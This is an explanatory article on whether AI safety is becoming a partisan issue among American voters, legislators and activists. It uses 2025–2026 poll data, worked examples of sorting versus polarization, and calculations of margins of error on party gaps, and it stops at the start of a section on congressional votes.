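# Whether AI safety is becoming a partisan issue in the United States, and what that changes in scenarios of AI's future

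## What it means for an issue to become partisan

An issue is partisan when a person's party predicts their position on it well. Abortion and climate policy are partisan in this sense in the United States. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer political issue. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and it is not yet clear whether it will become one party's cause or remain shared by both.

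The evidence on whether AI safety is becoming partisan is mixed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year halt on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill. Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn sponsored the amendment together, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Yet in late September 2026, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans told the polling center AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The party gap, which is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, was 22 percentage points.

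Both can be true because the senators were deciding which level of government may write AI rules, while the ordinary adults in the poll, fifteen months later, were judging how fast the technology is moving. The 22-point gap also calls for caution, because a similar question had produced a gap of only 5 points around 1 June 2026, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answered "too quickly" in YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence AI affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). Whether AI safety is becoming partisan depends on whose opinions one means and what those opinions are about.

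### Federal and state authority

The halt that the senators struck out was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. American states can legislate on most subjects, including consumer protection and child safety, without permission from Washington. Congress can regulate commerce across state lines, a power wide enough to cover nearly every commercial AI product, and the Constitution puts valid federal law above conflicting state law. State AI laws therefore generally stand until Congress acts. Congress can replace them with one national rule, or it can set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, which is called floor preemption. The 2025 moratorium would have held back state rules with no federal rules to replace them, though by the time of the vote it applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money, according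 to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the measure, had agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the halt to five years and exempted certain state laws. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, that deal collapsed during the Senate's voting session, and the senators struck out the ten-year version.

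A senator could vote against the moratorium and still favor preemption. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation" on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked the states, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Voters don't divide strongly by party on the matter either. In a February and March 2026 survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 15% of each party preferred the states, and the rest were unsure.

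### Sorting and polarization

In partisan sorting, people's positions on an issue come to line up with their party. In polarization, opinions move toward opposite extremes, so that "the middle loses to the extremes", as the political scientist Morris Fiorina puts it in *Has the American Public Polarized?* Either can happen without the other. Fiorina demonstrates this in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with small tables of imaginary liberals, moderates and conservatives, and the same method works for AI. For example, 100 imaginary voters could each be asked whether the government should impose binding safety rules on AI developers.

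| | 40 Democrats | 20 independents | 40 Republicans | All 100 voters | Party gap on "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 for, 10 unsure, 10 against | 10 for, 4 unsure, 6 against | 20 for, 10 unsure, 10 against | 50 for, 24 unsure, 26 against | 0 points |
| Sorted, not polarized | 32 for, 6 unsure, 2 against | 10 for, 4 unsure, 6 against | 8 for, 14 unsure, 18 against | 50 for, 24 unsure, 26 against | 60 points |
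| Polarized, not sorted | 25 for, 0 unsure, 15 against | 12 for, 0 unsure, 8 against | 25 for, 0 unsure, 15 against | 62 for, 0 unsure, 38 against | 0 points |

At the start, half of each party favors rules. After sorting, 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans do, but the national totals are unchanged, so a pollster who published only those would report no change. A Republican legislator, however, now has a party in which a fifth of voters support rules, down from half. In the polarized case, every unsure voter has taken a side, half of them each way. The average opinion again stays the same, but unlike after sorting, the parties remain alike.

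The sorted row could have come about because voters changed their minds about AI, or because twelve Republicans who favor rules traded parties with twelve Democrats who do not. Fiorina reads the research as showing that people change their positions more often than their party, with abortion a possible exception. In data from the web appendix to a book by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, 75% of Americans whose ideology and party came into line between 1994 and 1996 had changed their ideology. Few people are likely to leave a party over AI, so if the issue sorts, it will probably be mostly because Democrats and Republicans change their views on AI.

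*The Partisan Sort* (Levendusky, 2009) argues that, in American politics as a whole, ordinary voters since the 1970s have mainly sorted, and only a small minority have become more extreme. *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, treats sorting and polarization as two sides of one phenomenon, because the same survey data show Americans becoming better sorted and further apart at the same time. The objection is a reasonable one about the history, but the two concepts are still logically distinct, and polarization could still shrink the sizable middle on AI. In the June and July 2026 wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 35% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans expected AI's good and bad effects on the country to be about equal.

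### Cues, ownership and salience

Sorting requires voters to learn what their party thinks. They can learn this from party cues, which are signals from the party's leaders or media about its position. The standard account of how this works comes from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues and form answers on the spot from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds. When those ideas come from political figures they trust, their answers drift toward the party's position.

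Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) kept the core of that model but narrowed its claims. Evidence that presidents and candidates can move their followers' stated opinions had grown stronger, he wrote, but the same research showed that partisans gave those opinions little weight when voting: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He also conceded that politicians often shape their cues around what they guess the public will want. A party gap in a poll may therefore reflect loyalty more than conviction, and a leader who senses that the party's own voters deeply fear AI may decide not to give the cue.

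Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. John Petrocik established the idea in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, which covers elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates stress the problems their party has a reputation for handling well, and election results tend to depend on which problems voters are thinking about. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik and colleagues, 2003) classifies the economy and national security as issues with no settled owner, because either party can gain or lose on them depending on how events go.

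Neither party seems to own AI as an issue so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports whether respondents thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still a large gap, but the question may have widened it by naming two rival candidates, which prompts respondents to think about party.

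Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, not which position the person holds on it. In a study of the 1972 presidential election, Meier and Campbell set six conditions for saying that someone votes on an issue. The candidates must differ on the issue, and the voter must care about it, hold a position on it and know where the candidates stand. The voter's judgment of the candidates on the issue must also come before the vote and match it. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it is not voting on AI, and neither is one who sees a difference but votes based on prices. This is why large majorities can support AI regulation in polls for years without any politician losing a seat over it.

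### Four attitudes under one name

At least four separate opinions pass for "concern about AI safety":

- **Worry about AI in general** is the expectation that AI will do harm, whether to jobs, to truth or to humanity. In Annenberg's summer wave 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative effect on the country. In an April 2025 poll by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at UMass Amherst, 60% and 53% thought AI would threaten humanity's future.
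- **Support for binding safety rules** means support for enforceable duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which laws usually define by the computing power used in training. Common poll questions are much broader. In the same Annenberg wave 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but a person can say that with deepfakes or children's chatbots in mind. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls, asked more directly about advanced AI and reported that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development.
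- **Opposition to data centers**, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is often a local matter of electricity, water and land. In Annenberg's summer wave 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new ones in their area.
- **Distrust of AI companies** concerns motives. CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought these companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% that they were trying to replace human workers. In the same poll 71% credited them with trying to advance science and medicine.

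A homeowner can oppose a data center because of her power bill without having any view on whether an AI model might escape human control. An engineer who fears that loss of control may want both strict rules on AI and more data centers.

The four can change at different speeds. Between Annenberg's spring and summer waves, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, well outside sampling error, while the shares expecting harm from AI and wanting more regulation showed no statistically significant change. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so an attitude can spread quickly without sorting by party.

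Questions about AI tend to divide the parties sooner when they touch a subject that is already partisan. In the summer wave, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points, compared with 9 points on harm to privacy. Opinion on data centers could divide by party over their environmental effects. Binding rules on AI also touch a partisan subject, the long-running dispute over government regulation of business. Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored strict AI regulation, and that party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology and other traits. That result is less reassuring than it first appears, because ideology and party now overlap so heavily that holding ideology constant removes much of any party divide.

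People in both parties distrust the companies, which may slow the issue's division along party lines. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, responded to the Senate vote with "This is how you take on big tech!", as The Markup reported, and Blackburn warned that the moratorium would let large technology firms "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". According to Pew Research Center figures reported by Mahoning Matters, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, although Democrats are more likely to want regulation.

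Past polarization gives serious reason to doubt that the four attitudes will stay separate. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that partisans have divided across whole domains of policy rather than issue by issue. Zaller's data show that views can align even on issues with no clear logical connection. Among the best-informed quarter of voters in 2008, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. If voters come to see AI as a matter of business regulation, all four attitudes could divide along party lines together. The Annenberg figures suggest that this had not happened by the summer of 2026, but they cover only two survey waves four months apart.

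### Voters, legislators, donors and activists

Voters, legislators, and donors and activists can each divide along party lines on AI. Researchers observe voters through polls, legislators through votes and bills, and donors and activists through money and campaigns. Fiorina's review of the research finds that politicians and activists generally divide first, and the attentive public notices and follows. People who are more involved in politics are better sorted by party, and ordinary partisans remain far less sorted than the people who speak for them. Work he cites finds that within each party, primary voters are more alike and more extreme than general-election voters, and donors more so than primary voters.

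On abortion, delegates to the parties' presidential conventions had begun to diverge even before the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*. Democrats and Republicans in the public took nearly two decades to follow, and have moved apart since 1992. Voters can change their minds between elections, but members of Congress seldom alter their voting patterns, so Congress divides along party lines mainly when new members replace old ones.

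Zaller gives donors and activists an even larger role. He describes parties as coalitions of "policy demanders", interest groups and activists who work together to nominate candidates committed to their causes. These coalitions don't need to offer a policy just because voters want it. Zaller admits that he lacks strong evidence for this account as a whole. If it is right, a well-funded group that gains control of one party's nominations could divide the parties on AI while their voters still agree.

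Senators were united in the 2025 moratorium vote and voters were divided in 2026, which seems to reverse Fiorina's ordering, in which politicians divide first. But the moratorium vote did not test whether senators thought AI was moving too fast or whether they supported binding rules for frontier developers. By the time of the September poll, Trump had pushed back against slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* in the Los Angeles Times. Some Republican voters may have been following him. In the spring 2026 release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Levendusky said the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

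## Measuring the party gap in polls

Four checks help show whether voters are sorting by party on AI. The first is to follow a single question, asked in the same words, over several years. The second is to compare the party gaps on different questions, preferably within one poll. The third is to calculate the gap's own margin of error, which is larger than the one pollsters print for the whole sample. The fourth is to look up the full wording and who paid for the poll, because either can change both overall support and the party gap.

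### Following one question over time

Since 2021 the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, a party gap (Democrats minus Republicans) of −13 points. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, the share had fallen to 50% among Republicans and risen to 51% among Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

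The national result doesn't show this change. It only went from 52% to 50% between 2023 and 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The parties converged over those two years, so by this measure AI became a less partisan subject. But the gap moved 14 points in one direction and may not have stopped at zero. At the same speed, it would have reached about 8 points by June 2026, with Democrats more concerned.

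Pew asked the question again that month and found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, but it did not publish the result by party. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke the answers down by age instead. In a single year, concern rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, while the overall figure held steady. Democrats and Republicans may also have moved in opposite directions, but the overall figure can't show whether they did.

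The start of the series is also uncertain. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the share of Republicans was higher. The national figure was 37%, so if the parties were equal in size and everyone belonged to one of them, Republicans would be at about 43% and the gap would be about −12 points, nearly the same as in 2023. However, Pew introduced the 2021 question with a sentence about programs that "learn tasks that humans typically do", and dropped that sentence from the next survey. The national figure barely changed between the two surveys, but the sentence could still have affected the parties differently.

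Another pair of Pew surveys shows a faster change. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The gap went from 16 points higher among Republicans to 13 points higher among Democrats, twice the movement in general concern. The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump is the most likely explanation, because confidence in the government depends partly on who runs it. Anderson and Bishop also reported that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 18 points more than trusted their own country.

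Confidence in AI companies has also split by party. In 2024, about 60% of each party had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. The Axios Harris rankings show a similar split opening in company reputations (The Washington Times, 2026). Most people in both parties still distrust AI companies, but of the four attitudes, this is the one where repeated questions most clearly show a gap opening.

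Recent evidence on the other attitudes is mixed. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose 10 points among Democrats, and Fox News did not single out Republicans as a group with a large increase. By contrast, the party gap did not widen between the two 2026 waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey. The gap on whether the government has done "too little" to regulate AI went from 24 points in the spring to 22 in the summer. The gap on opposition to local data centers went from 18 to 15, and the gap on whether AI will harm the country went from 7 to 5.

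### Comparing different questions

The size of the gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask. The table below draws on several polls, most of them from 2026. AP-NORC interviewed adults from 24 to 28 September, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors caution in AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and published every question in *AI Toplines* (2026). The Program for Public Consultation (2026), a University of Maryland group that briefs people on policy proposals before asking their opinion, surveyed 2,509 adults in February and published the results in July. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) published a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, taken from 7 to 15 October.

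| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worry about AI** | | | | |
| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Pointer | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| **Support for rules** | | | | |
| Agree that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
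| Prefer a formal safety review before release, likened to that for new drugs, to light-touch oversight | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Support a formal safety review that "some White House officials" are considering | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Favor a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 85% | 79% | 6 |
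| Put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Coordinate with other countries rather than act independently | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| The government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 80% | 58% | 22 |
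| The US government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, Georgia only | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| **Trust in the regulator** | | | | |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025, 3,605 adults | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
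| **Data centers** | | | | |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Oppose building more data centers for AI | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, Georgia only | 79% | 47% | 32 |

The largest gap, 32 points, is on data centers in Georgia, more than double the national gap that Annenberg found in the summer. The gap is also at least 20 points on the pace of AI, whether the government is doing enough, and working with other countries. Democrats are less trusting than Republicans in both rows on trust, which have opposite signs only because one counts people who trust the government and the other counts people who don't.

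The smallest gap is on the safety review that White House officials were considering, where Republican support was 2 points higher. Gaps are also small, at 5 or 6 points, on a federal agency, the public interest and human control. AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to the Los Angeles Times, most people in both parties agreed on that and on protecting workers. Among other priorities, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

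One difference between the polls is that those with large party gaps asked people to judge the present, while those with small gaps asked them to choose a policy. Annenberg asked whether the government had done enough, and the Georgia pollsters asked whether it should be doing more. In 2026 that meant judging the Trump administration, and a Republican who would welcome a federal AI agency may still think the administration has done about the right amount. Questions about the government's record probably overstate how far the parties disagree about rules. They may be a better guide to how an election argument over AI would go, since candidates usually attack or defend a record.

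The wording of a question can also bring in an older dispute between the parties. Fox News made voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, a choice on which the parties already differed. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. The gap was smaller in two polls that asked mainly about AI. When the Program for Public Consultation asked whether the United States should work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were in favor. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, with arguments for and against, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported them.

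A comparison within one poll is cleaner because the same people answer every question in the same few days. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the widest gap was 17 points, on a choice between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation at all, where 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred the ban. The largest gap in the other direction was on restricting AI exports to adversaries, which Republicans favored by 11 points more than Democrats. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has a chapter headed "Partisan differences are negligible" and lists the 11 points on exports as the widest gap in the study. But the institute's own toplines show wider gaps, of 17 points on banning more powerful AI, 14 and 15 points on banning local data centers, and 12 points on drug-style review.

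Pollsters often report that majorities of both parties agree, but this doesn't show the size of the gap between them. In its spring release, the Annenberg Public Policy Center accurately reported that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans believed the government had done too little, but the party gap was 24 points. A Republican legislator deciding how to vote may care most that 53% of Republicans held this view, but someone who wants to know whether the issue is becoming more partisan needs to know the size of the gap.

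The regression by Eichen and colleagues found no significant effect of party, but it compares Democrats and Republicans of the same ideology, age and education. The voters candidates face aren't matched on these traits, so the regression doesn't measure the party gap either.

### The error of a gap

The margin of error that a pollster prints applies to a single percentage in the whole sample. A party gap compares two smaller groups, each with its own error. If a share *d* of Democrats and a share *r* of Republicans give an answer, and the poll includes *n*<sub>D</sub> Democrats and *n*<sub>R</sub> Republicans, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

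1.96 × √[ *d*(1 − *d*)/*n*<sub>D</sub> + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*<sub>R</sub> ]

AP-NORC's September shares were 0.76 and 0.54. With 850 respondents from each party, the terms under the square root would add up to 0.000507. The square root of that is 0.0225, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

That figure is too optimistic, because it assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample resembles the population. The AP-NORC Center (2026) weighted its July 2026 poll by 2024 presidential vote, among other things. Unequal weights increase the variance by a factor called the design effect, so the margin of error grows by the square root of that factor.

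The margin of error on a party gap can be estimated from the published margins for each party. In April, the AP-NORC Center (2026) polled 882 Republicans, with a margin of ±4.3 points, and 1,198 Democrats, with a margin of ±3.8. Simple random samples of those sizes would have margins of 3.3 and 2.8 points, so the design effects were about 1.7 and 1.8. With April's subsamples, the margin on a gap between 76% and 54% would be ±5.4 points. The June poll from the AP-NORC Center (2026) included more Democrats (1,706), but their margin was wider, at ±4.1 points, because the design effect was close to 3. With June's subsamples, the margin on the same gap would be ±5.8 points.

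If the September subsamples were similar, the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points. Their exact sizes matter little because, with a design effect of 1.8, just over 60 respondents from each party would have been enough to distinguish a 22-point gap from zero.

Smaller gaps in smaller polls are much less certain. The AI Policy Institute's poll included about 339 Republicans and 350 Democrats. Its full-sample margin of error, ±4.2 points, implies a design effect of about 1.85, which gives the 12-point party gap on drug-style review a margin of about ±9 points. The 5-point gap on the off switch has a margin of about ±7 points, so the data are consistent with both no gap and a true gap of 10 points.

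A change in the gap has a larger error still, because it combines estimates from four groups (two parties at two dates). Pew's 14-point swing, from −13 to 1, is well outside that error. Even if each survey had only 2,000 people from each party and a design effect of 1.5, the margin on the change would be about 5 points. Annenberg's surveys are smaller, with 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the summer wave. The 2-point fall in its gap on "too little" regulation has a margin of about ±10 points. That margin is somewhat too wide, since most respondents took part in both waves, but a 5-point widening of the gap could easily have gone undetected.

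These formulas cover only the chance error from random selection. AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg recruit people at random for their panels, and Fox News draws voters at random from a national voter file. The AI Policy Institute and the Program for Public Consultation use online panels that people choose to join. In a note on its own survey, the polling firm Narrative Strategies (2026) wrote that the usual margin "does not strictly apply" to such samples. The calculation still gives a useful minimum, because it shows how much a gap could vary by chance even if the people who join panels were just like everyone else.

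### Why different questions don't make a trend

On whether AI is moving too fast, YouGov found a 5-point gap between the parties in June, and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September. The difference may not reflect rapid partisan sorting over the summer, because the two polls used different wording, samples and answer options, any of which could have affected one party's results more than the other's.

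The answers a poll offers visibly affect the national figures. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% chose "not sure", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In AP-NORC's poll, the three answers on pace account for 99% of adults, leaving almost nobody undecided.

In YouGov's June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answered "too quickly", a gap of 5 points. Another 20% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans answered "about the right pace", which leaves 9% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans. If all of the remaining Democrats and none of the remaining Republicans had moved to "too quickly", the gap would have been 14 points, so undecided voters alone can't account for the difference between a 5-point gap and a 22-point gap.

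Chance alone probably can't explain the difference either. If YouGov had 500 respondents from each party and a design effect of 1.7, its party gap would have a margin of error of about ±7.5 points, and the 17-point difference between the two polls' gaps would have a margin of about ±9. An extreme split of the undecided combined with ordinary sampling error would be enough to explain it. But it's more likely that the gap widened somewhat between June and September, especially since Trump was arguing publicly against slowing AI down. Repeated polls by one pollster using the same question would be much better evidence than this comparison.

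Comparing other pairs of polls can mislead in the same way. In June the AI Policy Institute asked whether the government or the companies should lead on safety standards, and 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose the government. In October the Georgia pollsters asked about government regulation versus self-regulation and found a 21-point gap between the parties. Between the two polls, Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on self-policing, which may have widened the gap. But the larger gap could also reflect differences between the polls, since the later one covered a single state, reached people by telephone and asked about regulation in general rather than safety standards.

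Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew and AP-NORC count independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while the AI Policy Institute counts them as independents. In the institute's June survey, 31% of voters were neither Democrats nor Republicans, so moving those who lean into the parties would noticeably change who is in each group.

### Wording and the choices on offer

People tend to agree with a statement whatever it claims, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures come from questions open to this bias. In one survey, 82% of voters agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until the companies can show that they control them. The question included no opposing argument. In the same survey, the institute offered a choice between safety requirements and a ban on any AI more powerful than today's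 until research proved such systems safe. Only 21% chose the ban. The two proposals differ, but they are close enough that the 82% can't be taken as support for stopping development.

Agreement bias inflates support, but its effect on the gap is less obvious. If it adds 10 points in each party, the gap stays the same. It can shrink the gap, though, when nearly everyone agrees, because the parties have little room left to differ. On each of the institute's three agree-or-disagree questions about control, at least 82% of each party agreed, and the gaps were between 1 and 5 points.

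A forced choice avoids that problem because respondents have to reject one option to accept another, but the result depends on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of the voters the institute polled preferred to ban new data centers from their community. That share fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center with AI safety requirements and job protections. The drop was 19 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans, so the party gap hardly changed.

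Poll results also depend on words such as "careful" and "strict". In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development of AI to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, Democrats more often than Republicans. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the answer for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to name limited regulation, 48% to 42%, although a difference that small could easily be chance. Both questions mentioned China, but only Napolitan's used the phrase "strict government regulations" and allowed people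 to say they were unsure.

Naming politicians is the wording choice most likely to change the party gap. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a drug-style review, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it. When the institute described a review that White House officials were considering, Democratic support was 12 points lower and Republican support 2 points higher. Safety testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies had the support of 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. A bill in Congress to require safety tests, described without naming a party or official, had 72% support in both parties.

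Those numbers are consistent with the mention of Trump's administration working as a party cue, but they do not come from an experiment, and the questions also differed in their arguments and in the kind of answer they allowed. Another question mentioned executive branch leaders on both sides, some favoring innovation and others worried about security, and Democrats were again 12 points more favorable to safety review. Perhaps voters respond to officials only when it is clear which side those officials favor. To test that, a pollster would have to present the same proposal to two random halves of a sample and mention the officials to only one half.

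Demand Progress (2025), a group that campaigned against blocking state AI laws, told voters in its poll question that Republicans wanted to use the annual defense bill to stop states from regulating AI and that "Democrats oppose including it", then gave each party's reasons. The answers can show how voters would react to a partisan fight, but not whether they were divided before the pollster described one. On other questions in the same poll, the parties were close. Among the 2,257 likely voters surveyed, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

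Differences in wording also explain an apparent conflict between two findings on preemption. In Annenberg's survey, 15% of respondents wanted the states to take the lead on regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, half of voters would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules. Only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI altogether. Both results can be right, because a voter can prefer federal rules and still want her state to act while there are none.

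In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, a format that makes it harder to simply agree. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, aiming at safety rather than innovation raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. That preference is clear, but it looks more modest than the one in the Fox poll, where voters put the public interest before innovation by 80% to 19%.

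Americans in the experiment preferred safety and government authority. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the 51% to 49% split in Fox's poll. Left–right ideology made no difference to which proposals people favored. This gives only limited support to the view that AI had not yet become an ideological issue, because the result pools Americans with people in China, India and elsewhere, and left and right across seven countries are not the same as the two American parties.

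### Sponsors and their replies

Organizations that commission polls about AI often want a particular policy. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which reported the AI Policy Institute's first poll, described the institute as favoring a cautious approach. In that poll, which YouGov conducted, about three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In an institute poll a year later, 75% of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first to very powerful AI, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The institute had described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal that few people in either party would reject.

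The institute has a serious defense of its more recent work. In June 2026 it published the full wording of every question and asked about federal oversight in eight ways, most of which included the opposing case. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version. The institute also had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word in 2023, and reported that the results closely matched its own.

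Repeating the questions on a second panel addresses the concern that the institute's online panel is unusual, but not the concern about wording, since a slanted question would skew both panels' answers in the same way. The eight versions address the wording concern better, though the institute wrote all of them. Outside polls support the institute's findings on the direction of opinion more than on the size of the majority. Fox News polls, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conduct together, found large majorities for caution, while Napolitan found a plurality of 43%.

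The Program for Public Consultation ran its poll as part of a project to find common ground, and it says that none of the project's partners advocate policy positions. It chose its topics because earlier surveys had found that majorities of both parties agreed on them, so its poll shows bipartisan agreement on certain proposals but not that such agreement is typical of AI policy. Respondents also learn about each proposal before judging it, so the results are closer to what voters would think after some reflection than to what they think now.

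The group's later surveys make the agreement look broader. In May and June 2026 it questioned 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Across these states and districts, support for a federal AI agency ranged from 76% to 89% among Democrats and from 66% to 85% among Republicans.

The largest gaps in the table come mainly from news organizations and universities, and most of the smallest come from the AI Policy Institute and the Program for Public Consultation. Sponsorship could explain this, but these organizations also ask different questions. Groups that want regulation tend to ask about specific safety measures, on which the parties differ little, while news pollsters more often ask about the pace of AI or the government's record. Fox News found a gap of only 6 points on a question about the public interest and innovation, so independent pollsters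 can find small gaps too.

### Weakly held opinions

Much of the public has not thought hard about AI policy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its 2025 survey that knowledge of AI is "broad, but not deep", even though its campaign benefits if public demand seems settled. When pollsters let people say they are unsure, many do, as 23% did in Napolitan's poll.

Annenberg measured how firmly people hold their views by surveying the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of answers would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the spring answers did not help predict the summer ones. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country. This moderate figure does not show that people lack real opinions, since even their reports of how often they used AI, which concern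 their own behavior, had a correlation of 0.66. Answers about new data centers, where opposition rose sharply between the two waves, were less stable, at 0.55.

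## Reading votes and bills in Congress
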